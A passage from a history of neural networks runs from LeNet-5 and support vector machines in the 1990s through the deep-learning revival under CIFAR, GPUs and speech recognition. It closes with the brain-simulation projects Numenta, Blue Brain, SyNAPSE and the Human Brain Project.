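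By 1998 LeCun and colleagues had 60,000 training digits, about eight times as many as in 1989. The digits came from two government collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees wrote much more neatly, so training on one group and testing on the other would have been misleading. LeCun and colleagues therefore mixed the two to make MNIST. LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95 percent of the test digits, and adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies to the training set cut this to 0.8 percent.

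Training the network took two to three days on a 200-megahertz processor. In 1989 it would have taken several weeks and more data than anyone had, so nobody considered one that size. Digits were also an easy case, with only ten categories and small black-and-white images.

### Support vector machines

Researchers also had little theory to guide them. In principle, training could get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the network even though better weights exist. LeCun and colleagues wrote that this rarely caused trouble in practice, but called the reason "somewhat of a theoretical mystery".

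*Neural Network Applications* (Wiggins, Engquist and Looper, 1992), a review for the US Air Force, pointed out that theory guaranteed neither the best solution nor good results on new data, so only tests could settle such questions. In one test it reviewed, several methods learned from 300 examples to sort noisy waves into three classes. Backpropagation got 81.6 percent of 5,000 new waves right, and K-means, an older method based on comparing examples with averages, got 82.0 percent. After the testers added 19 inputs of pure noise, backpropagation still got 80.5 percent right, while K-means fell to 53.2 percent. Nobody could have derived the size of the neural network's advantage beforehand.

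The support vector machine came with a clearer guarantee. If a straight line can separate two classes of points, usually many other lines can too. The support vector machine uses the one with the widest gap on either side. Only the examples closest to the line, called the support vectors, affect its position.

Many problems have no such line, but adding products of the inputs often creates one. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so it has 307,720 products of two pixels, too many to handle comfortably in the 1990s. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik showed that the computer doesn't have to list them. It can multiply each pixel of a new image by the matching pixel of a support vector, add up the results and square the sum, which gives the same answer as comparing all the products one by one.

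Exclusive-or, which defeated the one-layer perceptron, makes a good example. Write the inputs as −1 and +1, so that the answer is "yes" if they differ. Two support vectors are enough, (1, −1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". The score for a new pair is its squared match with the first minus its squared match with the second:

(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)² = −4x₁x₂

This is +4 when the inputs differ and −4 when they are the same, so its sign always gives the right answer, and there are no hidden units to train.

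The search for the widest gap has a single best value and no local minima to get stuck in, so two people with the same data and settings will get the same classifier. Neural networks may end up different if they start with different random weights. Vapnik's theory also explained how a wide gap should help on new examples, by limiting the capacity h in the formula above. People still had to choose how to compare examples and how heavily to penalise mistakes, but a neural network required more choices.

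The method came from the same laboratories as the digit networks, and Boser had worked on both. LeCun and colleagues reported the following error rates on MNIST.

| Method | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|
| One layer of weights | 12.0% |
| Comparison with the nearest training examples | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network with 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| LeNet-1, the small convolutional network of 1989 | 1.7% |
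| Standard support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

LeCun and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks "outperform all other techniques", but they estimated that each figure was uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points. The best networks and the best support vector machine therefore performed about equally well.

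Most researchers did not have LeNet-5, and the network they could easily build, an ordinary one with 300 hidden units, made more than three times as many errors as a standard support vector machine. The support vector machine would have scored just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, because it used no information about how the pixels were arranged. LeCun and colleagues found this remarkable. Other people could therefore apply the method to text, genes or financial records without first spending years on a special design.

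For a company that read cheques, the amount of computation mattered too. The standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to recognise a digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5, although a simplified version with a 1.1 percent error rate needed only 650,000. LeCun and colleagues also expected the advantage of neural networks to grow with the size of training sets. But most training sets in the late 1990s were small, so researchers had good reasons to prefer support vector machines.

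### The AT&T break-up, expiring grants and rejected papers

AT&T announced in September 1995 that it would split into three companies. LeCun's research group stayed with AT&T, NCR took the business of selling cheque readers, and Lucent got the Bell Laboratories name and most of its engineers. LeCun has since blamed the split for ending the project, a plausible account but one based on his recollection. The product survived, since the banks began using it in June 1996, when the split was already under way.

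Most government money came from programmes with fixed end dates. If Alspector and Dietterich are right that DARPA's programme lasted eight years, it would have finished in about 1997. According to the summary of the SIENA survey, the Dutch government's first national programme, worth 1.7 million ECU, began in 1990 and ran for four years. The funding could have ended without officials turning against neural networks, because they only had to decide not to renew it.

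There is only limited evidence for the well-known claim that conferences rejected papers because they were about neural networks. In 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading conference named after the field, reported that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. Reviewers may have been prejudiced, but the neural-network submissions may also have been weaker because the best researchers had moved to newer topics. Stories of reviewers dismissing neural-network papers on sight come mainly from people whose papers were rejected.

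Some of the departures were no surprise, since the bandwagoners of the 1980s had never expected to stay long.

### Whether this was a winter

There is no sign of a general collapse in funding in the mid-1990s. From 1994 to 1998, Finland ran a programme to bring neural networks and fuzzy logic into industry, with 18 million ECU, over 80 companies and 14 research organisations. The Dutch government also started a new series of grants in 1994, just as its first programme ended. Spain and Portugal had no official programme to cut. There are fewer signs of new public money after 1998, but Japan's ten-year Real World Computing programme still had several years to go.

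Publication counts don't settle the question either. Wiggins and colleagues found well over 100 new applications a year described at three annual conferences in the early 1990s. Researchers also kept publishing during the supposed winter, when two specialist journals accounted for a steady share of AI papers. Neural networks did lose ground in machine learning, as both the NIPS figures and the test scores indicate. The word "winter" therefore fits their standing among machine-learning researchers from the late 1990s to about 2005, but not the whole decade or the companies that used them.

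Sales are a poor guide to what happened next, because successful neural networks became less visible. Kappen and colleagues had expected this, because it makes little sense to count a technology as a separate market once it is routine. By 1999 HNC was selling "predictive software solutions" and telling investors that neural networks were "a family of nonlinear, statistical modeling techniques".

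## 2004 to 2011: deep learning revived on small grants

By 2004, most machine-learning researchers had moved on to support vector machines and other methods. That year the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that brings together researchers from different universities and disciplines, agreed to support a small group who still worked on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a CIFAR member since 1987, directed the new programme until 2013.

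### The Canadian programme

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and David Fleet of Toronto helped Hinton propose the programme, which they named Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The proposal aimed to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways (quoted in Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Early members included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung.

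Brain research was a serious part of the programme. Hinton and Bengio both lectured on "deep" networks at a summer school in August 2007, but the talks listed in the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) also covered biological vision, illusions of lightness, and what happens when the two eyes see different pictures. The organisers chose 28 participants by competition for the first of these summer schools, in 2005.

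CIFAR did not employ the members or give them a laboratory. Researchers stay at their own universities and receive a relatively small amount of money, according to an evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the government department that partly funds CIFAR. CIFAR mainly pays for them to meet, typically two or three times a year.

Published figures for the programme's budget differ by a factor of ten. Some accounts put it at about $10 million over ten years, others at 10 million Canadian dollars a year. Neither Sandusky nor CIFAR's *Our Story* gives a figure, but the larger one is very unlikely given the institute's total income. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database records a federal grant of $25 million to the whole institute from April 2007 to August 2011, a little under $6 million a year. From 2012 to 2016, CIFAR raised an average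 of $1.62 from other sources for every federal dollar. If the earlier ratio was similar, its total income was about $15 million a year.

A programme costing $10 million a year would have used two thirds of that $15 million. CIFAR had 14 programmes by 2017, and dividing $15 million equally among them gives each about $1.1 million, close to the smaller figure. At roughly $1 million a year, the programme cost less than a tenth as much as the exploratory programme DARPA approved in 1988, even before adjusting for inflation. The research itself cost more, because members also had university salaries and other grants.

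### Training one layer at a time

The group's best-known early result was a way around the vanishing gradient. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained a network with three hidden layers one layer at a time, so that no correction had to travel through the whole network until the layers had learned something useful. "Belief net" is an older term from statistics for a network of linked probabilities.

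Each layer starts out as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified form of the network that Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had developed in the 1980s. It has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions, but units of the same kind do not connect. A unit adds its weighted inputs and switches on with a probability given by the logistic function, which is 50 percent for a sum of 0 and 73 percent for a sum of 1.

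Training this machine does not require labels. The program sets the visible units to match an image, and the hidden units switch on or off in response. It then works backwards from the hidden units to produce a reconstruction of the image, and updates the hidden units again. The change in each weight is

Δw = η(⟨vh⟩ for the image − ⟨vh⟩ for the reconstruction)

where v and h are the values of the two units that the weight connects, 1 for on and 0 for off, η is the step size and the angle brackets mean an average. The weight rises if the two units are on together more often for the image than for the reconstruction.

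Suppose an image has two pixels, both on, and a hidden unit has weights of 1 and −1, with all thresholds at zero. The hidden unit's sum is 0, so it has a 50 percent chance of switching on. If it does, the first pixel has a 73 percent chance of being on in the reconstruction and the second a 27 percent chance. Suppose the first comes on, the second stays off, and the hidden unit stays on. The first weight doesn't change, because the first pixel and the hidden unit were on together in both the image and the reconstruction. The second pixel was on in the image but off in the reconstruction, so with a step size of 0.1 its weight rises from −1 to −0.9. This makes the hidden unit slightly more likely to reproduce that pixel.

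The original Boltzmann machine was slow because it had to run for a long time before each correction. Hinton had found by 2002 that one or a few reconstructions were enough in practice. This shortcut failed on networks with several hidden layers, so Hinton and colleagues applied it to one layer after another. For handwritten digits, the procedure was:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine with 500 hidden units on the images, without labels.
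2. Freeze its weights and run every image through it, which turns each image into a pattern across the 500 units.
3. Train another machine with 500 hidden units on those patterns, as if they were images, and freeze it too.
4. Train a top layer of 2,000 units on the resulting patterns together with ten label units, one for each digit.
5. Adjust the weights of the whole network, so that the lower layers can adapt to the ones above them.

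The finished network had about 1.7 million weights. Hinton and colleagues made the final adjustments with their own procedure, but other groups soon used backpropagation for that step. The earlier steps then became known as "pretraining" because they gave backpropagation a better starting point than random weights.

Hinton and colleagues also proved that adding layers in this way can improve a lower bound on the probability that the network gives to the training data. This was more theory than neural-network researchers usually had, but the proof covers how well a network models the images and does not guarantee that it will classify them correctly. The proof also assumes, to simplify the analysis, that all layers are the same size, which was not true of the digit network.

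On the 10,000 test digits of MNIST, the network had an error rate of 1.25 percent. Hinton and colleagues compared this with 1.4 percent for support vector machines and 1.5 percent for the best networks trained by backpropagation alone. The lead over support vector machines was 0.15 percentage points, or 15 digits, which is not much larger than the uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points that LeCun and colleagues had estimated for such scores.

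The comparison also left out methods that used any knowledge of geometry. That was a fair way to test a general learning method, but better methods for reading digits already existed. LeNet-5 had reached an error rate of 0.8 percent in 1998, and another convolutional network reached 0.40 percent in 2003. The 2006 result mattered because it gave researchers a reason to think that networks with many layers could be trained in general, including on problems where nobody knew how to design a convolutional network.

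### Graphics processors and plain backpropagation

Larger networks needed faster computers, and this time the hardware came from the video-game market. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which suits the long lists of multiplications and additions in a neural network. Researchers had tried them by 2005, but they had to express every calculation as a graphics operation, and the speed-ups were modest. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a language similar to C that let people write ordinary programs for its GPUs.

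In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University reported training deep belief networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. They cut the time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. They still trained the networks layer by layer, and a Swiss group tested whether this was necessary.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues worked with Jürgen Schmidhuber at a research institute near Lugano on *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They suspected that backpropagation could train deep networks if it had more time, so they ran it on a graphics card, which was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. To supply more examples, their program rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training digits slightly differently before every pass, so the network rarely saw the same image twice.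 The networks were neither convolutional nor pretrained.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Errors on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 digits wrong, and its second guess was right for 30 of those. The previous record was 39 errors, so the Swiss network's lead could easily have been luck. A tie would have been nearly as informative, because its competitors had used convolutional designs and one had also used pretraining. Training this network would have taken more than six months at a fortieth of the speed. The card performed up to five billion weight corrections per second, almost five times the rate Adaptive Solutions had claimed for four of its CNAPS chips in 1991.

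The result implied that researchers could do without layer-by-layer training if they had enough computing power and labelled examples. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

Their table suggests that hardware was not the whole explanation. The smallest network had fewer weights than the deep belief network of 2006 and only two hidden layers, yet it made well under half as many errors. Much of that improvement probably came from training on the distorted images, which helped it recognize digits that were slightly tilted, for example. The deep belief network was trained without them. Extra layers and units brought the error down from 0.49 to 0.35 percent, but the network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five, so depth alone did not determine accuracy.

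Cireşan and colleagues also replaced the logistic function with a curve that LeCun's group had recommended in 1998. Its slope reaches 1.14, compared with 0.25 for the logistic function, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the corrections. Researchers could have used this fix years earlier, but without a GPU they would have waited months to find out whether it worked.

The experiment left open whether pretraining was useful, because Cireşan and colleagues did not try it on their own networks. They thought it looked promising for small training sets. Distorting an image of a digit is an easy way to make another labelled example, because the digit stays the same. For many other problems, labelled examples were scarce and nobody could make more.

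### Speech recognition

Digit recognition already worked well enough for commercial use, so a slightly better score was of little value to a company. Speech recognisers still made many mistakes, and companies wanted people to be able to talk to their phones.

Speech recognisers of that period cut a recording into very short slices. An acoustic model scored how well each slice matched each part of each phoneme, and the rest of the system searched for the most probable sequence of words. For about thirty years, the usual acoustic model had been a Gaussian mixture, which describes each sound as a combination of bell curves. In 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton replaced the mixture with a deep belief network in experiments at Toronto.

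The replacement takes an extra step because a network estimates the probability of each speech sound given the recording, while the recogniser needs the probability of the recording given the sound. By Bayes' theorem, dividing the network's estimate by how common the sound is gives a score proportional to the probability the recogniser needs. If the network gives 0.6 to a sound that makes up 10 percent of speech and 0.3 to one that makes up 2 percent, the scores are 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 and 0.3 / 0.02 = 15, so the recording fits the rarer sound better. The recogniser then takes into account which words are likely to come next.

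The most striking result came from Microsoft, where Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu reported in 2011 that a deep network had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations by almost a third, from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The old system was a well-tuned Gaussian mixture, an established method, so the comparison was fair, and the margin was far too large to be luck.

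Groups at IBM and Google also found that deep networks were significantly more accurate. Microsoft put a deep network into its voice search and Google put one into Android 4.1 (released in 2012), according to a summary of the change written at the time and reproduced by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

Speech networks moved from laboratory to product in about three years. NETtalk had impressed people just as much in the 1980s but never became a product. The newer networks had the advantage of fitting into a system that already worked. A company could replace the acoustic model, keep everything else and measure the difference on its own recordings, much as NCR had used LeNet-5 inside a cheque reader. The speech systems were the first of the new period to reach a mass market, and they did so before most people outside the field had heard of deep learning.

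### DARPA's return

DARPA started a programme named Deep Learning in 2009, after what Alspector and Dietterich call "a bit of a downturn" in its funding for neural networks. They write that the best example of learning in a deep system at the time was the deep belief network of 2006. That is generous to the newer work, because LeNet-5 had been used to read cheques since 1996 and also fits their definition of a deep system, which is one with more than two layers of trainable weights.

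Convolutional networks were also still in use. According to CIFAR's *It's only impossible until it's not*, by 2010 Google was using them to blur faces and licence plates in Street View photographs, and DARPA was using them to detect large obstacles from a distance.

Alspector and Dietterich report that DARPA's investment "bore fruit" after a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012. But the winning network came from Hinton's group in Toronto, and the timing does not show that DARPA's programme contributed much to it. The programme more clearly gave American researchers another source of money, three years before companies began to compete for them. DARPA ran it without anything like the national study and talk of atom bombs that had accompanied its 1988 programme.

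### How much of it was a new name

The term "deep learning" was partly promotional. Neural-network researchers had good reason to want a new label, because in 2000 papers with "neural networks" in the title had been less likely to get into the field's own leading conference. "Deep" accurately described a network with many layers, but it also suggested profundity and made a subject from the 1940s sound new. Even Cireşan and colleagues, who called backpropagation an "ancient algorithm", put "deep" at the start of their title.

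Researchers also continued to compare networks to minds. Hinton and colleagues promised to show what happens "in the mind of the network", meaning the pictures of digits it generated when they ran it from the top down.

Technical claims were much more restrained than those of 1958 or 1988. Researchers mostly reported error rates on public tests, so anyone with a suitable computer could check them, and rivals had a strong incentive to do so. When researchers exaggerated, they usually overstated a small lead. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) combined several networks and lowered the error rate from 0.35 to 0.31 percent, a difference of four test digits, which they called "another substantial improvement".

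The grander claims came later, mostly from institutions describing their own past. *Our Story* says that members of the Canadian programme "created computing systems that mimicked human intelligence". *Creating computers that work like the human brain*, a page from Brain Canada, a foundation that supports brain research, credits the programme with "creating computers that think more like us". Up to 2011, the group's main practical successes were in recognising digits, objects in small photographs and speech sounds.

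### Who kept the field alive

CIFAR has also claimed that its support was indispensable. Its *Something to celebrate* (2018) says deep learning developed with CIFAR's support when no company would have invested in the research. Elissa Strome, who runs Canada's national AI strategy at CIFAR, was more careful when she told a parliamentary committee that neural networks were unpopular in 2004 and funding was hard to find.

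The broader claim is wrong. AT&T paid for LeCun's convolutional networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. Microsoft researchers built the convolutional network that set the MNIST record in 2003, and were trying out neural networks on GPUs by 2005, well before the speech results. A company, Lifeware, supported the Swiss work of 2010, as did a government innovation agency that was paying for a system to read filled-in forms. Companies were willing to invest in neural networks that read documents, but were much less interested in open-ended research on how to train deep ones. Strome's version is accurate on that last point.

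Schmidhuber has objected for years to histories that give most of the credit to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He has a strong case on the ideas. His student Sepp Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient in 1991, and in 1997 the two published long short-term memory, a network for sequences that lets corrections pass through it without fading. They kept working through the years when, according to CIFAR, the field depended on Canada. The 2010 result showed that the method behind the Canadian group's revival was not essential.

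It is hard to tell what CIFAR's money achieved, because its members did most of their research on other grants. The government's evaluators said the same about all of the institute's programmes. About two thirds of the members surveyed across those programmes said that frequent contact with one another had greatly helped them, but researchers have little reason to criticise a body that funds them.

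The programme's million dollars a year was too little to sustain a whole field, but it paid for a few dozen people to meet regularly and for students to be trained when few departments taught neural networks. The field would very probably have survived without it, in Switzerland, at Microsoft and in the banks. The programme's influence is easier to see after 2009, when the method spread quickly because Hinton's students took it to the speech groups at Microsoft, IBM and Google themselves.

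## 2005 to 2013: money and publicity for brain-like computers

The Canadian programme spent roughly a million dollars a year, mostly on meetings. Larger sums went to people who wanted machines to copy the brain much more closely. Four projects attracted most of the attention: the start-up Numenta (from 2005), the Swiss Blue Brain Project (from 2005), DARPA's SyNAPSE programme (from 2008) and the European Union's Human Brain Project (from 2013).

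Some of their leaders already knew one another. In May 2006 Dharmendra Modha of IBM chaired a meeting on "cognitive computing" that drew more than 165 people, as Modha (2014) recalls in *Cognitive Systems Colloquium*. The speakers included Jeff Hawkins of Numenta, Henry Markram of Blue Brain, and Robert Hecht-Nielsen, whose company HNC had sold neural-network boards in the 1980s.

### Spikes instead of errors

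A unit in a deep network computes a number from the weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on at once. A spiking unit builds up a charge over time, as a nerve cell does. When the charge reaches a threshold, the unit sends out a brief pulse, or spike, and the charge resets to zero. The charge also leaks away, so the timing of the inputs matters.

Suppose a unit keeps 90 percent of its charge from one millisecond to the next and fires when its charge reaches 1. If it receives 0.3 every millisecond, its charge rises to 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, and it fires in the fourth millisecond. If it receives only 0.08, the charge levels off at 0.8 and the unit never fires.

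This can save energy, because a silent unit sends nothing. It also makes training harder, because a spike is all or nothing, like the output of the threshold units of the 1960s.

Brain simulations relied instead on a rule that Markram had helped to discover in real nerve cells. A connection gets stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Unlike backpropagation, the rule uses only the timing of the two cells, not errors on a task. A network that uses it may pick up regularities in its input, but the rule does not push the network towards correct answers.

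### Numenta

Hawkins had designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer. He believed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses one learning procedure for sight, hearing and language, so anyone who worked it out could apply it to all three. He founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm, and Dileep George, a doctoral student. According to Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* (2005), he hoped to solve problems "for which no other known solutions exist", including general machine vision, language understanding and robotics.

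Numenta's software modelled how a single layer of cortex might learn sequences, predict what comes next and detect unexpected input. The models had between 1,000 and 5,000 cells. VentureBeat's *After nine years of research, Numenta finally has apps* (2014) reported that the first product, Grok, which monitored rented Amazon servers for unusual behaviour, went on sale that year. This was useful, but far simpler than understanding language. Dubinsky admitted that the product had taken longer than expected.

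The project was small. The New York Times' *Jeff Hawkins Is Finally Ready to Explain His Brain Research* (2018) describes five other researchers working in one room, and reports that Hawkins paid for most of the project but would not disclose the amount. Xconomy's *Numenta Lands $6,000,001 New Funding Round* (2013) records one investment in February 2013. Numenta got far more publicity than its size would suggest, probably because of Hawkins's reputation.

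### Blue Brain and the cat

Blue Brain began as a partnership between IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), where Markram worked. IBM wanted to show off Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Markram's group built each model cell from hundreds of electrical compartments to approximate the millions of channels that carry a real cell's signals.

Markram promised much more than a research tool. In a 2009 lecture, he said that a human brain could be built in ten years. He told a reporter in *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (IEEE Spectrum, 2009) that he wanted a conscious machine that would search the internet by itself, "Like a Pinocchio". This goal was about as bold as the Navy's talk of a conscious perceptron in 1958.

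Meanwhile, Modha had started a competing project at IBM. His group used much simpler cells and simulated more of them in each new simulation (Modha 2009, *Archives for 2009*).

| Date | Scale | Neurons | Synapses (connections) | Processors | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 40% of a mouse | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 10 |
| April 2007 | Rat | 56 million | 448 billion | 32,768 | 10 |
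| March 2009 | 1% of a human | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 100 to 1,000 |
| November 2009 | Cat | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 147,456 | 100 to 1,000 |

These figures cover only the cortex. The cat-scale simulation treated each neuron as a single point that spiked, and its connections followed statistics from studies of real cats. The computer had 144 terabytes of memory, or about 17 bytes per synapse, which left little room for biological detail. When the group showed the network the IBM logo, activity spread through the layers in waves that resembled recordings from real brains. The network did not learn the logo, and Modha wrote that the simulation did not behave like a cat.

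The publicity was less careful. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Modha's co-author Horst Simon worked, announced the work as the *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex*. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) said that IBM had "replicated the cerebral cortex of your average house cat" and repeated the phrase "near real-time", although one second of activity took about 2 to 17 minutes to compute. But Modha corrected the journalists who interviewed him, saying that it was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain.

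Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him calling the announcement a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". He objected that Modha's simulated neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels, so a billion of them were no closer to a cat's brain than a thousand.

He was right that "cat" was a misleading label, but "hoax" was unfair because IBM had published the numbers and described the simple neurons it used. The simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize and deserved it, since the prize is for high-performance computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, noted that the group had spread the work over 147,000 processors so evenly that their loads differed by only 0.3 percent. His praise is somewhat more credible because his university was working for IBM's competitors.

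Sebastian Seung, an early member of the Canadian programme, argued in a book excerpt, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, that Markram's objection also applied to Blue Brain. Markram's cells were more realistic, Seung wrote, but nobody knew how the cells of the cortex are wired together, so Blue Brain connected them at random wherever their branches touched. The project also had no clear test of success. Biologists had the wiring diagram of a roundworm with only 300 neurons, but nobody had simulated its whole nervous system. More computing power would not have helped, because the missing information was about the cells themselves.

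Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* was less critical of both men but noted that neither simulation had senses or muscles. The simulations' activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's behavior.

### The forecast for 2019

Modha forecast that a human-scale simulation might run in nearly real time by 2019. The cat-scale model was 4.5 percent of the size of the human cortex. In the run he used for the forecast, it went at 1/83 of real speed on a machine that did half a million billion operations per second. A human-sized model would be about 22 times larger and would have to run 83 times faster, which would take some 900 million billion operations per second, or roughly one exaflop. Supercomputers were improving quickly enough to reach this by about 2019.

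The first exaflop machine arrived in 2022, so the hardware forecast was quite good. In November 2012, IBM's group had already passed human scale by a simple count, with a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses that ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The simulation still did nothing that a person does. DARPA's 1988 comparison of computers with a fly had failed for the same reason, because engineers knew how to increase a system's size but not how to reproduce an animal's behavior.

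### DARPA's chip

SyNAPSE, which also paid for Modha's simulations, was meant to produce hardware. DARPA had IBM compete with teams led by Hewlett-Packard and HRL Laboratories, a research company in California. By August 2013 IBM and its partners had won about $53 million, including $12 million for the next phase, according to *IBM creates new foundation to program SyNAPSE chips inspired by human brain* (2013). HRL had received about $34.5 million by 2011.

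IBM's chip, TrueNorth, came out in August 2014 with a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Each of its 4,096 cores kept its memory beside the circuits that used it and worked only when a spike arrived. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reported that the chip used less than 100 milliwatts of power and, on pattern-recognition tests, about a hundredth as much energy as a conventional system.

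Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, accurately announced that the TrueNorth chip met DARPA's target of a million neurons. IBM's long-term goal was a system with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that used one kilowatt. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would have had enough neurons and stayed within the power limit, but would have had only 2.6 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the goal. This shortfall is serious because a network stores what it has learned in its synapses.

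TrueNorth also could not adjust its own synapses, although the "A" and "P" in SyNAPSE stand for "adaptive" and "plastic". It worked best when it ran deep learning. IBM's researchers trained a convolutional network with a form of backpropagation on conventional computers and then copied it onto the chip. insideHPC's *AFRL Taps IBM to Build Brain-Inspired AI Supercomputer* (2017) reported that the chip came close to the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-100, a test with small pictures in 100 categories, while handling over 1,500 pictures a second on 200 milliwatts.

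### The Human Brain Project

Markram won his largest grant in 2013, when the European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes. He had explained in Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that he wanted to model everything from genes to behaviour. He said the project could simulate the human brain cell by cell within a decade.

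The Human Brain Project was supposed to get €1 billion but received €607 million over ten years, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In 2014, during the project's first year, Markram and two other executives cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting the project's management and science. The board dissolved the three-person executive committee in February 2015.

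The project never simulated a human brain. It did produce a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, a detailed map of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, and EBRAINS, a platform where other scientists can use its data and tools. One group built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin, and recruited 356 people for a trial in French hospitals.

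Opinions of the project's record differ. The European Commission's outside experts reached a "strongly positive" conclusion, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, complained, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." They can both be right, because the project could produce good neuroscience without delivering what Markram had promised. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge doubted that the project would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If so, the exaggeration helped the scientists win funding but later made it easy for critics to fault them for falling short.

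### Where the money went

Before the August 2013 award, DARPA had given IBM's team about $41 million over nearly five years, or $8 million to $9 million a year. This was eight or nine times the Canadian programme's estimated annual budget. The Human Brain Project averaged about €61 million a year.

The comparison exaggerates the funding gap. Chips and supercomputers cost more than meetings, and the Canadian members had other grants for their research. DARPA was also paying for deep learning from 2009. The European money came too late to have deprived deep learning of support when it needed it most. Even so, anyone who judged by budgets and headlines in 2009 would have been wrong about which kind of neural network would soon be useful.

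One reason is that the brain-like projects mostly measured progress by the number of neurons and synapses, so those numbers grew. The deep learning groups measured errors on public tests, so they could easily spot and drop changes that made the score worse. Hinton described the difference in a 2013 talk, quoted in The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014). He said that Markram "just knows how to make something more and more like the brain", while Hinton wanted to start with methods that worked and make them more like the brain only where this helped.

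Hawkins replied that deep learning might be "the greatest thing in the world, but it's not a brain theory". That is true, and a good reason for a neuroscientist to look elsewhere for one, but Numenta had promised working machines. His better argument was that brains learn from sequences, while most deep networks of that period dealt with still images. Andrew Ng conceded that deep learning researchers had not yet found a satisfactory way to learn from sequences.

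The other projects had different aims. Markram wanted to study diseases such as Alzheimer's and autism as well as build a mind. DARPA wanted low-power chips for drones, robots and soldiers who have to carry their own batteries, and TrueNorth did use little power. These are good reasons to fund the work, though they don't make the forecasts of human-like machines that helped to sell it any more accurate.

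### The same projects in 2026

Blue Brain, which the Swiss government funded, closed at the end of 2024. EPFL's closing statement, *Blue Brain Project*, lists algorithms for building and simulating an entire mouse brain, published in around 300 papers. The project's *Press Resources* give a total of 70 million modelled neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain. A non-profit foundation now offers the project's tools to other scientists.

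Numenta turned to selling machine-learning services with partners such as Intel. It also won $2.7 million from the Gates Foundation to develop Hawkins's theory as open-source software, as Quach (2024) reported in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*. In January 2025 Numenta moved that work into a separate non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project.

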